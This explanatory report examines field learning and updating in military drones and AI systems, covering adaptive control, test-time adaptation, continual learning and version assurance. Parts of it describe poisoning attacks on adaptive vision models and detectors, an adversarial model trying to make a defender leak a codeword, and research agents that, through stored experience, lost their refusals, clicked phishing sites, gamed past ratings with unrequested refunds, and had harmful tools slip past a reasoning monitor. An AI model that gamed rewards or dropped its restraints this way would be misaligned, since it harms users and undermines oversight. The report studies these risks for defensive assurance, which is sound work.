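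*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) retrained a filter on successive waves of unfamiliar jailbreaks. The filter usually reached its best performance within two small training steps, but some attacks took as many as 38, and its best performance was often lower for more complex attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter in commercial use that is already updated this way. Software monitors live traffic for new kinds of jailbreak or harmful request, and once it confirms one, AI agents produce an updated filter.

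Drone makers could borrow the idea of generating variations. Engineers could turn a few photographs of a new Russian decoy into thousands of synthetic pictures of it at other angles, in other weather and beside other objects, then retrain their vision models on those without waiting for more footage. No public test has measured how well this works for drones.

Rapid updates are harder at the front than at a language-model company, which can record every prompt and answer and update one filter on its own servers. A drone that attacks a decoy is destroyed, and its crew may count the strike as a success. If nobody notices the mistake, nobody collects the example, and even very fast retraining won't help.

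Peng and colleagues also warned that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm, because the first few attacks succeed before anyone can react. An army can accept losing a few FPV drones to a new decoy while its engineers retrain the model, but it cannot accept a strike on a civilian vehicle as a way to learn what the model gets wrong.

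## How a system can learn in the field

Retraining a vision model is slow partly because the data has to leave the front and the new model has to be sent back. Online learning would avoid both transfers, because the drone would adjust its own model to the conditions it had just encountered. In the simple model, this would shorten the response time R. If the enemy needs 14 days to build a countermeasure and the drones adapt in an hour instead of 14 days, exposure falls from 50% to about 0.3%. This assumes that the drones can detect when something has gone wrong, which they often can't do.

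### The update rule

A system that learns online repeats three steps. It makes a prediction, receives some signal of how wrong the prediction was, and changes its parameters slightly to reduce the error. In symbols:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇ℓ(θₖ)

Here θₖ denotes the parameters after k updates, and the loss, ℓ, measures the latest error. The gradient, ∇ℓ, is the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters the opposite way. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

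Suppose a drone's software has one parameter, its estimate of the sideways acceleration caused by wind. The estimate starts at zero, but the sensors measure 2 metres per second squared. If the loss is half the squared error and η is 0.25, each update removes a quarter of the remaining error. The estimate rises to 0.5, then to 0.875, and after eight updates the error is down to 0.2. With η at 1, the estimate would jump to every new reading, including the noise. With η above 2, the error would grow at each step.

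In the wind example, the drone can learn from its errors because it can measure its own acceleration a moment after predicting it. It has no sensor that can check whether a vehicle it classified as a tank really was one. Nobody labels its pictures during a mission, and if it strikes a decoy, its crew may never find out. Designs for learning in the field therefore differ mainly in what they use as the error signal.

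### Flight control

Engineers have used rules of this kind for decades in adaptive control, where a controller adjusts its own parameters during operation. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) traces the field to the design of autopilots. The X-15, an American rocket plane that first flew in 1959, was one of the earliest aircraft to use adaptive control. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky note in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the programme is widely considered a success apart from a fatal accident in 1967, when the aircraft behaved abnormally. They reproduced that behaviour in a simulation that included the adaptive controller.

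Between 2006 and 2008, NASA flew a piloted aircraft with a neural network that learned during flight. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), the problems included unpredictable behaviour when the aircraft met flight conditions or faults that the designers had not expected.

One way to reduce this risk is to limit how much the system can change. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) describes a drone whose neural network learns beforehand, from 12 minutes of flight data, what different winds have in common. In flight, the software changes only the coefficients that mix these patterns. The drone flew precisely in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, and the researchers proved that the controller was stable.

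Two experiments at the University of Zurich let the software change much more. *Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) used the gap between measured and predicted acceleration to correct a simulation of the drone, then retrained the flight controller inside that simulation. The drone received a new controller every five seconds. In a test with a strong simulated disturbance, the drone hovered 1.23 metres from its target with the original controller and about 0.1 metres away with the adapted one. The method also worked on a real drone with 37% more mass and a fan blowing at it.

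Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, started with a cautious controller that reached 2 metres per second. After about 100 seconds of flight, the drone had learned to reach 7.3 metres per second. When they clipped its propellers and added a 60-gram weight, one update removed most of the extra error this caused in its path. In both experiments, the learning ran on a workstation with a powerful graphics card instead of on the drone, and took about nine seconds per update in the later one. Both also used a motion-capture system to measure the drone's position. An attack drone under jamming would have no access to a workstation or a motion-capture system.

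Smaller hardware may be enough for some vehicles. DARPA's *Learning Introspective Control* programme develops software that updates a vehicle's control rules in real time after damage or other surprises. The agency's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) describes testing equipment the size of a mobile phone on Army robots. In late 2025, Aurora Flight Sciences tested its version on a small uncrewed boat that had to hold its position relative to a larger one. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI Control on USVs* reports that the boat stayed in the safe zone 63% of the time under manual control and 94% when the software guided it. This comparison does not isolate the benefit of learning, because a good autopilot that never learned might also have beaten manual control.

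### Adapting a vision model without labels

Test-time adaptation changes a trained model during use, based only on unlabelled inputs. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) illustrates why this might be useful. A standard image classifier is right about 76% of the time on ordinary photographs but only 18% of the time on corrupted ones.

Most methods change only a few parameters, typically in the layers that rescale signals inside the network. A common substitute for the missing labels is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model's prediction is. If the model gives an object a 60% chance of being a truck and a 40% chance of being a tank, reducing the entropy raises the probability of "truck". This helps if the model's initial prediction is usually right, but otherwise it reinforces errors. The method should therefore cope better with haze or a dirty lens than with a good decoy,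 which the model already classifies as a tank.

Adaptation also takes time, and a camera keeps delivering new frames. If adapting doubles the time spent on each frame, the model misses half the frames and has to be twice as accurate on the rest to get as many right as it would without adapting. Sreeram and colleagues compared nine methods under various time limits. The method that usually performed best without a limit lost 211 of the 240 timed tests.

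Some methods run on very small computers. *BoTTA* (2025) found that one of them made a model 2.25 times as accurate after adapting to 512 samples, and needed only 8% more peak memory on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. It recommends adapting periodically instead of continuously. *LeanTTA* (2025) notes that the usual methods need large batches of data and a lot of memory, and are unstable on compressed models. Its alternative uses no gradients, keeps nothing from one input to the next, and ran on an even smaller Raspberry Pi.

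These tests used models that give one label to a whole input, while a drone has to find a small vehicle somewhere in the picture. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) called test-time adaptation "barely explored in detection", which may be a little strong, since *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) lists several methods for detectors. Some adjust the detector until the statistics of its internal signals match those from training. Others use a "teacher" copy of the model to draw boxes around objects, then train the working copy on the boxes that seem reliable.

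Most of these methods were built for street scenes and other pictures full of familiar objects. Pictures of engine blades are harder because most show no defect, which leaves the model few boxes to learn from. A drone crossing kilometres of empty fields would have the same difficulty.

### Learning new kinds of object

Test-time adaptation cannot add a class that the model lacks, such as a new type of vehicle. Continual learning aims to do this by teaching a model a sequence of tasks without making it forget the earlier ones. The version closest to what a weapon would need is class-incremental learning, in which a single model has to tell apart all the classes it has learned so far.

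Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, argue that machines should learn "on the job". Ordinary training assumes that a system will meet only the kinds of object it was trained on, which is false in an open environment. They also want the system to keep learning without engineers having to retrain it periodically. Their example is a robot that greets hotel guests. It compares a new face with everyone it knows, and treats the person as new if even the closest match is too different. It then checks whether the newcomer matters to its job, perhaps by looking for luggage. If so, it asks the guest's name, takes some pictures and learns to recognise them.

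The guest's answer provides a label that is usually correct and takes no extra work to obtain. Liu and colleagues built a working example of their design as a chatbot, which always has someone to talk to. A drone that meets an unfamiliar vehicle has no one as reliable to ask. It could send a picture to its operator, but jamming may have cut the link, and the operator may not recognise the vehicle either.

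### Sharing what one drone has learned

Most attack drones fly only once, so whatever a drone learns is lost unless it transmits it before impact. In one design, federated learning, each drone sends the changes to its model's parameters to a hub, which averages them and sends the result to the whole fleet. These changes can take much less bandwidth to send than video, but the drone still needs a working radio link.

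The closest military example is a trial that Australia, Britain and the United States held in England in April 2023 under their AUKUS defence partnership. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) reports "live retraining at the edge of models in flight" and says the three countries exchanged models between their drones. ("At the edge" usually means on the device or close to it.) Janes (2023) adds that the teams modified the models in flight to include new targets. The War Zone's *Drone Swarms Got Targeting System Updates In Flight In Recent AUKUS Demo* notes that the US Air Force had already updated target-recognition software aboard a U-2 spy plane in flight.

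The three governments released few technical details, so it is unclear whether the drones learned anything by themselves. In a statement about a later trial, *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* (2024), the British government said that an AI team "retrained and deployed AI onto the platforms". If the first trial worked the same way, people decided what the models should learn, retrained them very quickly and sent them to the drones in an over-the-air update. The drones would then have shared models, but not anything they had learned by themselves.

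### Agents that defend military computers

Some of the most detailed military proposals for learning in the field concern software that protects the computers inside vehicles and weapons. A NATO research group set out one design in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019). The group assumed that malware would get into a drone or vehicle while jamming cut it off from human experts, so a software agent on board would have to find and fight the malware alone. Theron, Kott and colleagues argued in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018) that such agents must learn because malware and methods of attack keep changing.

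The agent would record its actions, what it observed after each one, and a score for the outcome. In one example, it finds an unexpected file and deletes it, but then sees traffic from the enemy's control server, so the episode scores slightly below zero. When the agent next has to choose an action, it can look for past episodes that began like the present one and repeat what worked. A neural network could instead learn to predict the score of each possible action.

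Somebody has to define the score. Kott and colleagues suggested that experts could rate how strongly each observation points to an attack and the agent could add up the ratings, but they offered this as an illustration and said it would not really work. They also considered letting the agent learn its own scoring rule, which would make the agent more flexible but add risk.

They described three options for learning during a mission. The agent could learn nothing and rely on what engineers had loaded. It could learn about enemy attacks only to report them, without changing its behaviour. Or it could learn fully and change its behaviour as it went. The reporting option would suit drones too, since engineers could use the reports to retrain the model and test it before anyone relied on it.

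At the time, the group knew of no agents with these abilities. Five years later, *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) reported that autonomous cyber agents were "still not used in practice". The usual training method, reinforcement learning, needs thousands or even millions of practice rounds that each start from a known state, and nobody can reset a real network that often. Agents also tend to fail when the network or the attacker changes. Oesch and colleagues suggested rapid retraining in simulation as an intermediate step.

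### Learning against an attacker that adapts

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, tested online learning against an opponent that was also adapting. The defender was a language model with about 8 billion parameters. It had to obey several rules at once, such as keeping a codeword secret, while a second model wrote messages designed to make it break one. After each failed attempt, the attacker received feedback and tried again. Without learning, the defender broke no rules in 54% of cases when the attacker had one attempt, 27% when it had three (the number allowed in the main experiment) and 16% when it had five.

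The system used two data-centre processors, one to run the defender and one to train it. After each exchange, a program checked the reply against the rules and gave it a reward of 1 or 0. The system stored the exchange and its reward in a buffer of up to 512 examples. Once the buffer held 32, the trainer repeatedly drew 32 at random and adjusted a small set of added parameters to increase the reward, leaving the original model unchanged. Each update took 5 to 10 seconds, and the system loaded the new parameters straight into the running defender.

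Fallah and colleagues used 100 scenarios in five groups of 20 and averaged the results over nine trials. They compared defenders trained with three algorithms to one that did not learn and one that only had feedback from earlier attacks added to its prompt.

| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Drop on earlier groups (points) | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
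| Feedback added to the prompt | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

In self-distillation, a slowly changing copy of the model is given the checker's written feedback, and the defender learns to imitate that copy's improved answers. The 61.2% figure is a better guide than 75.2% to how the defender would perform against new attacks, because by the end it had trained on all five groups.

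Reusing old examples improved REINFORCE++ when the system kept each one for up to 25 updates, but REINFORCE++ collapsed when the limit was 50. Self-distillation kept improving at 50.

These results show that a model can learn fast enough to gain on an adapting attacker, at least over 100 scenarios. The attacker was weaker than it might have been, since it learned only from text in its prompt. More importantly for weapons, a program graded every reply correctly and immediately. For comparable feedback, a drone would need something like an operator who saw the result of every strike and always knew what it had hit.

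### How much of this is in use

Vehicles have flown with adaptive control since 1959, although the examples here are research vehicles, not production weapons. Adaptive control changes how a vehicle moves but not which target it chooses. It can still cause a crash, but the vehicle can measure its own errors, and engineers can limit how much the control parameters change.

Learning that changes what a weapon treats as a target is much less mature. The AUKUS trials came closest, but people seem to have done the retraining. In 2024 the British government said that the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven", so it was not yet in regular service. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that people still had to modify and train the models used on drones. There is little public evidence from 2026, so it is uncertain whether anyone has fielded a weapon that learns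 new targets by itself.

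## What can go wrong when a fielded system keeps learning

An enemy can mislead a system that keeps learning in the field by controlling the data it learns from. Suppose a sensor guards a position by listening for drones' radio signals. It keeps a running average of the background noise, treats that as normal, and raises an alarm when a signal is well above it. After each reading, the new average is 95% of the old one plus 5% of the reading. If the enemy sets 20 readings in a row to the same higher level, only 0.95^20, or about 36%, of the old average remains. The sensor's normal level has then moved about 64% of the way to the enemy's chosen level, and a drone that transmits at that level may no longer set off the alarm.

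A smaller weight makes the sensor harder to steer. With a weight of 0.01, the enemy needs about 100 readings for the same effect, while with a weight of 0.2 it needs only five. But if the noise rises for a harmless reason, such as a friendly unit setting up its radios nearby, a sensor with a weight of 0.01 also takes about 100 readings to catch up, and may raise false alarms until it does. The average moves in the same way whoever caused the change, so any weight that lets the sensor adapt quickly to harmless changes also makes it easy to steer.

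### How far an enemy can steer a simple learner

An obvious defence against data poisoning, ignoring readings that look abnormal, slows the attacker but does not stop it. Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated the effect in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Their detector accepts an input only if it lies within a distance r of the current average, so the attacker does best with inputs right at that limit. If each input has a weight of 1/n, each one at the limit moves the average by r/n. With n = 20, which gives the sensor's weight of 0.05, 20 such inputs move the average by r and 100 move it by 5r.

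A detector that keeps every input in its average is much harder to steer, because each new input counts for less than the one before. To move the average by D times r, an attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) inputs, where n is now the number of inputs the detector started with. For n = 20 and D = 5, the attacker needs about 2,950 inputs instead of 100. But by then a new input has a weight of only about 0.0003, so the detector also barely responds to real changes.

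Kloft and Laskov also found a limit that doesn't require the detector to stop adapting. If the attacker supplies only a share v of the inputs, the legitimate ones keep pulling the average back. The expected shift then never exceeds v/(1 − v) times r, however long the attack lasts. For a share of 5% this is about 0.05r, and for a share of 50% it is r. The result assumes that normal conditions stay the same and that the detector accepts every legitimate input. It suggests that an army should worry most about sensors that get a large share of their data from the enemy, which includes most sensors pointed at the enemy.

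### Poisoning a vision model during use

Test-time adaptation, which adjusts a vision model during use without labelled data, has the same weakness. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) reported that even a small share of poisoned inputs could do significant damage. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) objected that earlier studies had assumed an unrealistically strong attacker, for example one that could see other users' images or deliver all its poisoned images before normal use began.

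In Su and colleagues' own tests, the attacker had a copy of the original model but not of the adapted version, and could not see other users' images. It was still strong, because it supplied half of all the images and could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range. Su and colleagues counted the errors on the other users' images, which were small photographs with heavy artificial corruption.

Without an attack, the simplest adaptation method was wrong 19.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% for a model that did not learn. The table shows how that method performed under two kinds of attack as the researchers added one defence after another. One attack used images that left the model very uncertain, and the other used images that it confidently misread.

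| Defences | Errors, uncertain images | Errors, confidently misread images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Skip images on which the model is uncertain | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Also require consistent answers on altered copies of each image | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Also average the model's changes slowly over time | 19.8% | 20.2% |

With all three defences, the attacks did almost no damage. The error rates of two more advanced methods that already had this kind of protection rose from about 16% to at most 21%, even when the attacker sent the poisoned images close together. In a changed environment, a system that does not learn can do worse than one that keeps learning under attack. On a harder set of photographs, even the worst-affected method had an error rate of 78% under attack, compared with 82% for the model that did not learn.

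Each defence has a drawback. Skipping uncertain images may discard pictures of new vehicles, which the model could learn the most from. Checking altered copies takes extra processing, and a small onboard computer may already be too slow to process every frame. Slow averaging delays the response to real changes, just as a small weight does in the noise sensor.

The defences also look weaker against a newer attack, described in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), that made the model misread only images carrying a chosen mark, such as a patch on an object. The model handled other images much as before, so someone watching the overall pattern of its answers would have little reason to suspect an attack. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time. Skipping uncertain images did not help, because the model was more certain about the poisoned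 images than about normal ones. Slow averaging cut the success rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the poisoned images, not designed specifically to beat averaging, raised it to 41%.

Filters for ordinary retraining have a similar problem. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that looks for poisoned examples in a training set. It caught all the examples from one attack, but only 12.67% after the researchers adapted the attack to evade it. Disguising some other attacks made them much less effective. Retraining away from the front at least gives people time to inspect the data and test the result.

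These attacks were digital and would be harder to carry out with paint or nets in front of a drone that may fly for only a few minutes. The attack by Nguyen and Nguyen also works only if the poisoned and marked images pass through the same update, which is more likely at a hub that adapts one model to video from many drones than on a single drone.

Another defence is to keep some data and one version of the model out of the enemy's reach. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, built a prototype for US Navy cameras meant to track activity on ships' decks. Its active set of parameters learns from new images while a reserved set stays fixed. The active set can replace the reserved one only if it meets performance standards and a human supervisor approves, though the approval requirement can be turned off. The system also stores a test set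 to check that the model can still do what it could before.

The researchers tested the prototype on pictures of handwritten digits that turned further and further from upright. Learning kept accuracy up when the pictures changed slowly, but made no significant difference when they changed quickly. The stored test set is also limited to what people knew when they assembled it. If an enemy taught the model that a new launcher was a lorry, the model could still pass every test on older vehicles.

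### Failures that need no enemy

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a model learns new ones, which happens because both depend on the same parameters. If a drone's model learns over snow for a week, each update improves its results on snow, but nothing in the update rule prevents a change that makes it worse over forest. In the experiment by Fallah and colleagues, forgetting lowered the language model's score on earlier groups of scenarios by 4 to 9 points, depending on the method. Their scenarios were all of one general type, so a model that moved between very different landscapes might forget more.

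The usual remedy is to keep old examples and mix them into the training. This takes up memory, and anyone who captured a drone would also get the examples stored on it.

A model that learns from its own answers can also reinforce its mistakes. Su and colleagues' simplest method, which had halved errors when there were 10 kinds of object to tell apart, increased them when there were 100. Even without an attack, it was wrong 60% of the time, compared with 46% for the model that did not learn. With more kinds of object, the first guess is wrong more often, so there are more mistakes to reinforce. One attempted attack lowered the method's error rate to 34% instead of raising it. Better methods had error rates of about 30% without an attack, so this failure is avoidable, at least on test images.

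Slow drift is harder to notice because no single change looks serious. Suppose engineers compare each version with the one before and allow accuracy to fall by up to one percentage point. A model that loses half a point with every update passes each time, but after 20 updates it is 10 points worse. Comparing each version with the original would catch this. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of drift in two language models that trained themselves on coding problems they had written. In tests every 10 steps over 200 training steps, the share of safe responses to harmful requests gradually declined.

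Drones that learn separately will also come to behave differently from one another. If two of the noise sensors with a weight of 0.05 start out identical but are placed in sectors where the noise differs by 10 decibels, their normal levels will be 6.4 decibels apart after 20 readings. More complicated systems can diverge even when they do the same work. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEABench* that the same task can lead an AI agent to make one lasting change to itself in one run, a different change in another, and none in a third. Nobody seems to have published measurements of this divergence in a fleet of drones.

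Like Ukraine's many local versions, this variety makes the drones harder for the enemy to counter but also harder for pilots to switch between. Sharing what the drones learn would keep them alike, but it would also spread anything the enemy has taught one of them. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) studied models that adapt locally and pool their changes, and found that more frequent pooling made poisoning more damaging.

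### Agents that became less safe with experience

The best recent evidence that experience can weaken a system's restraint comes from AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or code editor to carry out tasks. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), this can happen when an agent retrains its own model or collects experiences that override its original constraints.

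Shao and colleagues found that AI agents can become less safe as they learn, whether they store notes or retrain their models. A coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and stored the strategies that had helped. Its model did not change, but with those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and fully carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%. Another agent, which had trained itself to use a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites that it had previously avoided.

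The agents also learned shortcuts from their records of past success. In one example, a customer-service agent whose refunds had earned good ratings began to offer refunds that nobody had asked for. In 40 test cases that the researchers wrote by hand, several leading models chose what had scored well before, rather than what the user or the business needed, more than 60% of the time.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents built on seven different models collect experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful ones. All seven became less safe, both in web tasks and when controlling a simulated household robot. Before learning, the robot agents carried out 16% to 30% of harmful instructions, depending on the model, and afterwards 21% to 39%. Safety did not recover in longer runs of up to 800 steps.

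To check whether the longer prompts were to blame, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The rates mostly stayed close to their starting levels, so the content of the experience seems to matter. Most of it described how to get a task done, with nothing about when to refuse. Adding examples of refusals made the agents safer, but also made them refuse harmless tasks more often.

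Das and colleagues reported the most dramatic figures, from tests of a personal assistant that could rewrite its own instructions, memory and tools. After it had done so, it acted unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while an identical assistant that could not change acted unsafely in none. The zero largely reflects how the researchers chose the tests, because they had searched for cases in which only the learning assistant acted unsafely. Across all the tasks they tried during the search, the learning assistant acted unsafely 32% of the time and the fixed one 24%. This comparison is fairer, though the search still favoured tasks that exposed the learning assistant. Learning also made the assistant more useful, raising the share of the 720 tasks it completed from 36% to 47%.

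A monitor that read the agent's written reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst when the fault was in a tool the agent had written earlier, because the reasoning could look harmless while the tool caused the harm. One such tool hid sensitive details only if the agent told it to.

A drone's vision model does not read or refuse instructions, so these percentages are weak evidence about today's weapons. They are more relevant to language-model agents that might plan missions or direct several drones. The cause Zhao and colleagues identified could also affect simpler systems. A weapon that learned from its successful strikes would have many records of attacks that went well and few of occasions when it was right not to attack.

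### Which version acted

After a strike on the wrong target, investigators need to know what software the weapon was running. If the weapon changes only through updates, its version number identifies a file that somebody tested and can run again, but if the weapon learns online, the number identifies only the version it started from.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, describes learning over time as "internal drift". It calls for constant monitoring, periodic re-testing and careful configuration control, which means keeping an exact record of what each system contains. This would be hard to do for a system that learns quickly, since one that updated itself every 10 seconds would go through 360 versions an hour.

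A system could let investigators recover a particular version of its model in two ways. It could save the model's parameters after every update, which is practical if learning changes only a small number of them. Or it could save the starting model and everything needed to repeat the learning, including the inputs in order, any random choices and when each update took effect. Without a record of the random choices, repeating the same mission could produce a different model. Fallah and colleagues' system recorded how many updates the model had received before each answer, but it saved full copies only after every 20 scenarios. For most answers, an investigator could therefore identify the version that gave them but might not be able to run it again.

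It is harder to rebuild the version of the system an attack drone was running, because the drone usually destroys its own records when it hits something. It would have to transmit them before impact, and jamming may prevent that. A short cryptographic fingerprint of the current parameters would be much easier to send. Investigators could use it to confirm that they had rebuilt the right version, but it would not help them do the rebuilding.

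Once they have the right version, investigators can test whether learning caused the mistake. Das and colleagues gave the same task to an agent that had learned and one that had not, then traced the failure to a particular stored change. With a drone, investigators could play the recorded video to both the original model and the adapted one. If both pick the wrong target, the fault was already in the version that officials approved. If only the adapted model does, investigators have to find out what it learned from, who allowed it to learn there, and whether the enemy supplied the data. The investigation is much easier with a design like the Navy prototype, in which a learned version has to pass a check before it replaces the reserved one, because there are fewer versions to keep and a person may have approved each one. But the drone cannot use what it has learned until the check is complete,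 which loses some of the speed that made online learning attractive.

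## What is lost when the tested version is replaced

With ordinary updates, an army can at least know which version its drones are running. It may still know little about how that version behaves, because most of its test results come from earlier versions.

### What a test result proves

Suppose an army wants its drones to fail on fewer than 1% of flights. If one version's real failure rate were 1%, its chance of completing n flights without a failure would be 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 flights without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the version's failure rate is below 1%. If the engineers allow for one failure, they need 473 flights. A drone that fails on 0.5% of flights meets the army's requirement, but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 flights without a failure.

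The calculation assumes that the flights are independent and resemble combat. 299 flights in one morning against one jammer would prove much less. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) raises the concern that treating related tests as independent makes reliability claims too optimistic.

The result applies to only one version because the software is part of what the engineers tested. If no test results carry over to the next version, an army that updates every two weeks needs 299 trials for each of 26 versions, or 7,774 trials a year. This might be affordable for FPV drones, since 7,774 of them cost roughly $4 million to $5 million at the prices Lyutyy gave, and many would survive a test flight. It is impossible for Patriot, because Ukraine was receiving 12 interceptors a month in 2026, and 299 live shots for a single version would use up about two years'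 supply.

### What can carry over

Engineers rarely have to repeat every test after an update. If the update changes only a table of radio frequencies, the results of earlier motor and battery tests should still be valid, and the engineers can concentrate on testing the radio. But they have to correctly identify what the change affects.

Simulation makes trials much cheaper, though the simulator needs testing too. The F-35 programme declared its simulator ready for operational tests in September 2023, when it still had 65 known deficiencies, according to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. Engineers can test a vision model on thousands of recorded flights in a day, but the recordings contain only what earlier drones encountered.

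Statistical methods can also reuse the old version's record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, asked how much that record proves about a replacement that engineers believe to be better. Suppose the old version's failure rate is known to be p, and the engineers are confident to degree c that the new version is no worse. Before any tests of the new version, its expected failure rate could be as high as:

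1 − c(1 − p)

With p = 1% and c = 95%, the limit is about 6%. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the new version is worse, because the formula assumes that a worse version fails every time. A few tests rule out a version that bad, and on the same assumptions, ten trials without a failure lower the limit to about 1.2%. The 1.2% is an expected rate, which is a weaker claim than 95% confidence, and it depends on the engineers having good reasons for their 95%.

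Littlewood and colleagues also warn against treating the new version as if it were the old one, even when it is certainly no worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the old version has a fault that appears in half of all uses. Ten tests would almost certainly reveal the fault if it were there. If the update makes the fault appear in only a tenth of uses, the new version is better, but if it has the fault, it still has a 35% chance of passing all ten tests.

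### Negative flips

With a vision model, it is especially hard to tell what an update leaves unchanged, since training the model to ignore a new decoy can change how it classifies an ambulance. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured negative flips in models that classify photographs. The table gives the flips as a share of all test photographs.

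| Change | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, trained again | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Larger model of similar design | 30.2% | 25.9% | 4.9% |
| Twice as many training pictures | 28.6% | 23.7% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 kinds of object instead of 500 | 19.3% | 23.7% | 8.1% |

In every 1,000 pictures, the larger model corrected about 93 of the old model's mistakes but made about 49 new ones. Average accuracy shows only the net improvement of about 44. Continuing to train the old model instead of starting afresh did not prevent these new mistakes, called negative flips, either.

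The last row most closely resembles an army adding a new type of vehicle. Its error rates cover only the original 500 kinds of object, so they show that learning new kinds made the model worse at the old ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) also identifies added classes as the most likely cause of negative flips, and notes that even pictures the old model classified confidently can flip.

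Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by training the new model to match the old one's outputs, especially on pictures the old one had classified correctly. For the larger model, this cut negative flips from 4.9% to 2.9% but raised the error rate by about half a percentage point. Averaging the outputs of 16 models for each version worked better, though a small drone computer could hardly run that many.

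An update can also make a model vulnerable to attacks that the previous version resisted. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, compared seven image classifiers that their developers had hardened against adversarial examples. When a more resistant model replaced a less resistant one, attacks succeeded on roughly 2% to 6% of pictures where they had failed before.

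The remedy for ordinary negative flips could make this much worse. In one update, Yan and colleagues' method reduced ordinary flips from 3.3% to 1.2%, but the share of pictures that lost their resistance rose from 6.3% to 26.1%. An army that tested this update only on normal pictures would think it had gone well. Angioni and colleagues' method, which includes adversarial examples in the training, brought ordinary flips to 2.3% and the share of pictures that lost their resistance to 6.0%.

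Newer models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines six language model updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the old models solved 121 to 296, depending on the update, and the new models failed on 17 to 40 of the problems the old ones had solved.

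Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, and found none that worked for every task and update. This makes it harder to apply one proposed remedy, mentioned in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), which is to keep the old model and choose between the two models' answers case by case. When Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model, they lost some of the new model's correct answers too. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain.

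Engineers can at least find negative flips among their stored test pictures by comparing the two versions' results on each picture. They can then check whether the new mistakes are harmless or involve, for example, civilian vehicles.

### Operators who learned the old version

People who work with a system learn where it makes mistakes. A pilot may know that a drone's vision lock is unreliable near trees and take manual control there. If an update changes where the lock fails, that knowledge can mislead the pilot.

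*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with online workers, who judged whether objects in a game were defective. An AI recommended an answer that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the right answer computed, for no gain or loss. Accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average, so to make money workers had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

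Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. The teams did better when the update introduced no new kinds of mistake, but worse than with the old version when it did, because workers had to learn the AI's weaknesses again. Their results later levelled off.

Bansal and colleagues also retrained models on real data about crime, credit and hospital deaths. The new models were more accurate overall but got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases that the old ones had got right. These shares are unusually high, probably in part because the old models had learned from only 200 examples and the new ones from 5,000. Penalising new mistakes during training removed some of them with little loss of accuracy, but removing more made the models less accurate.

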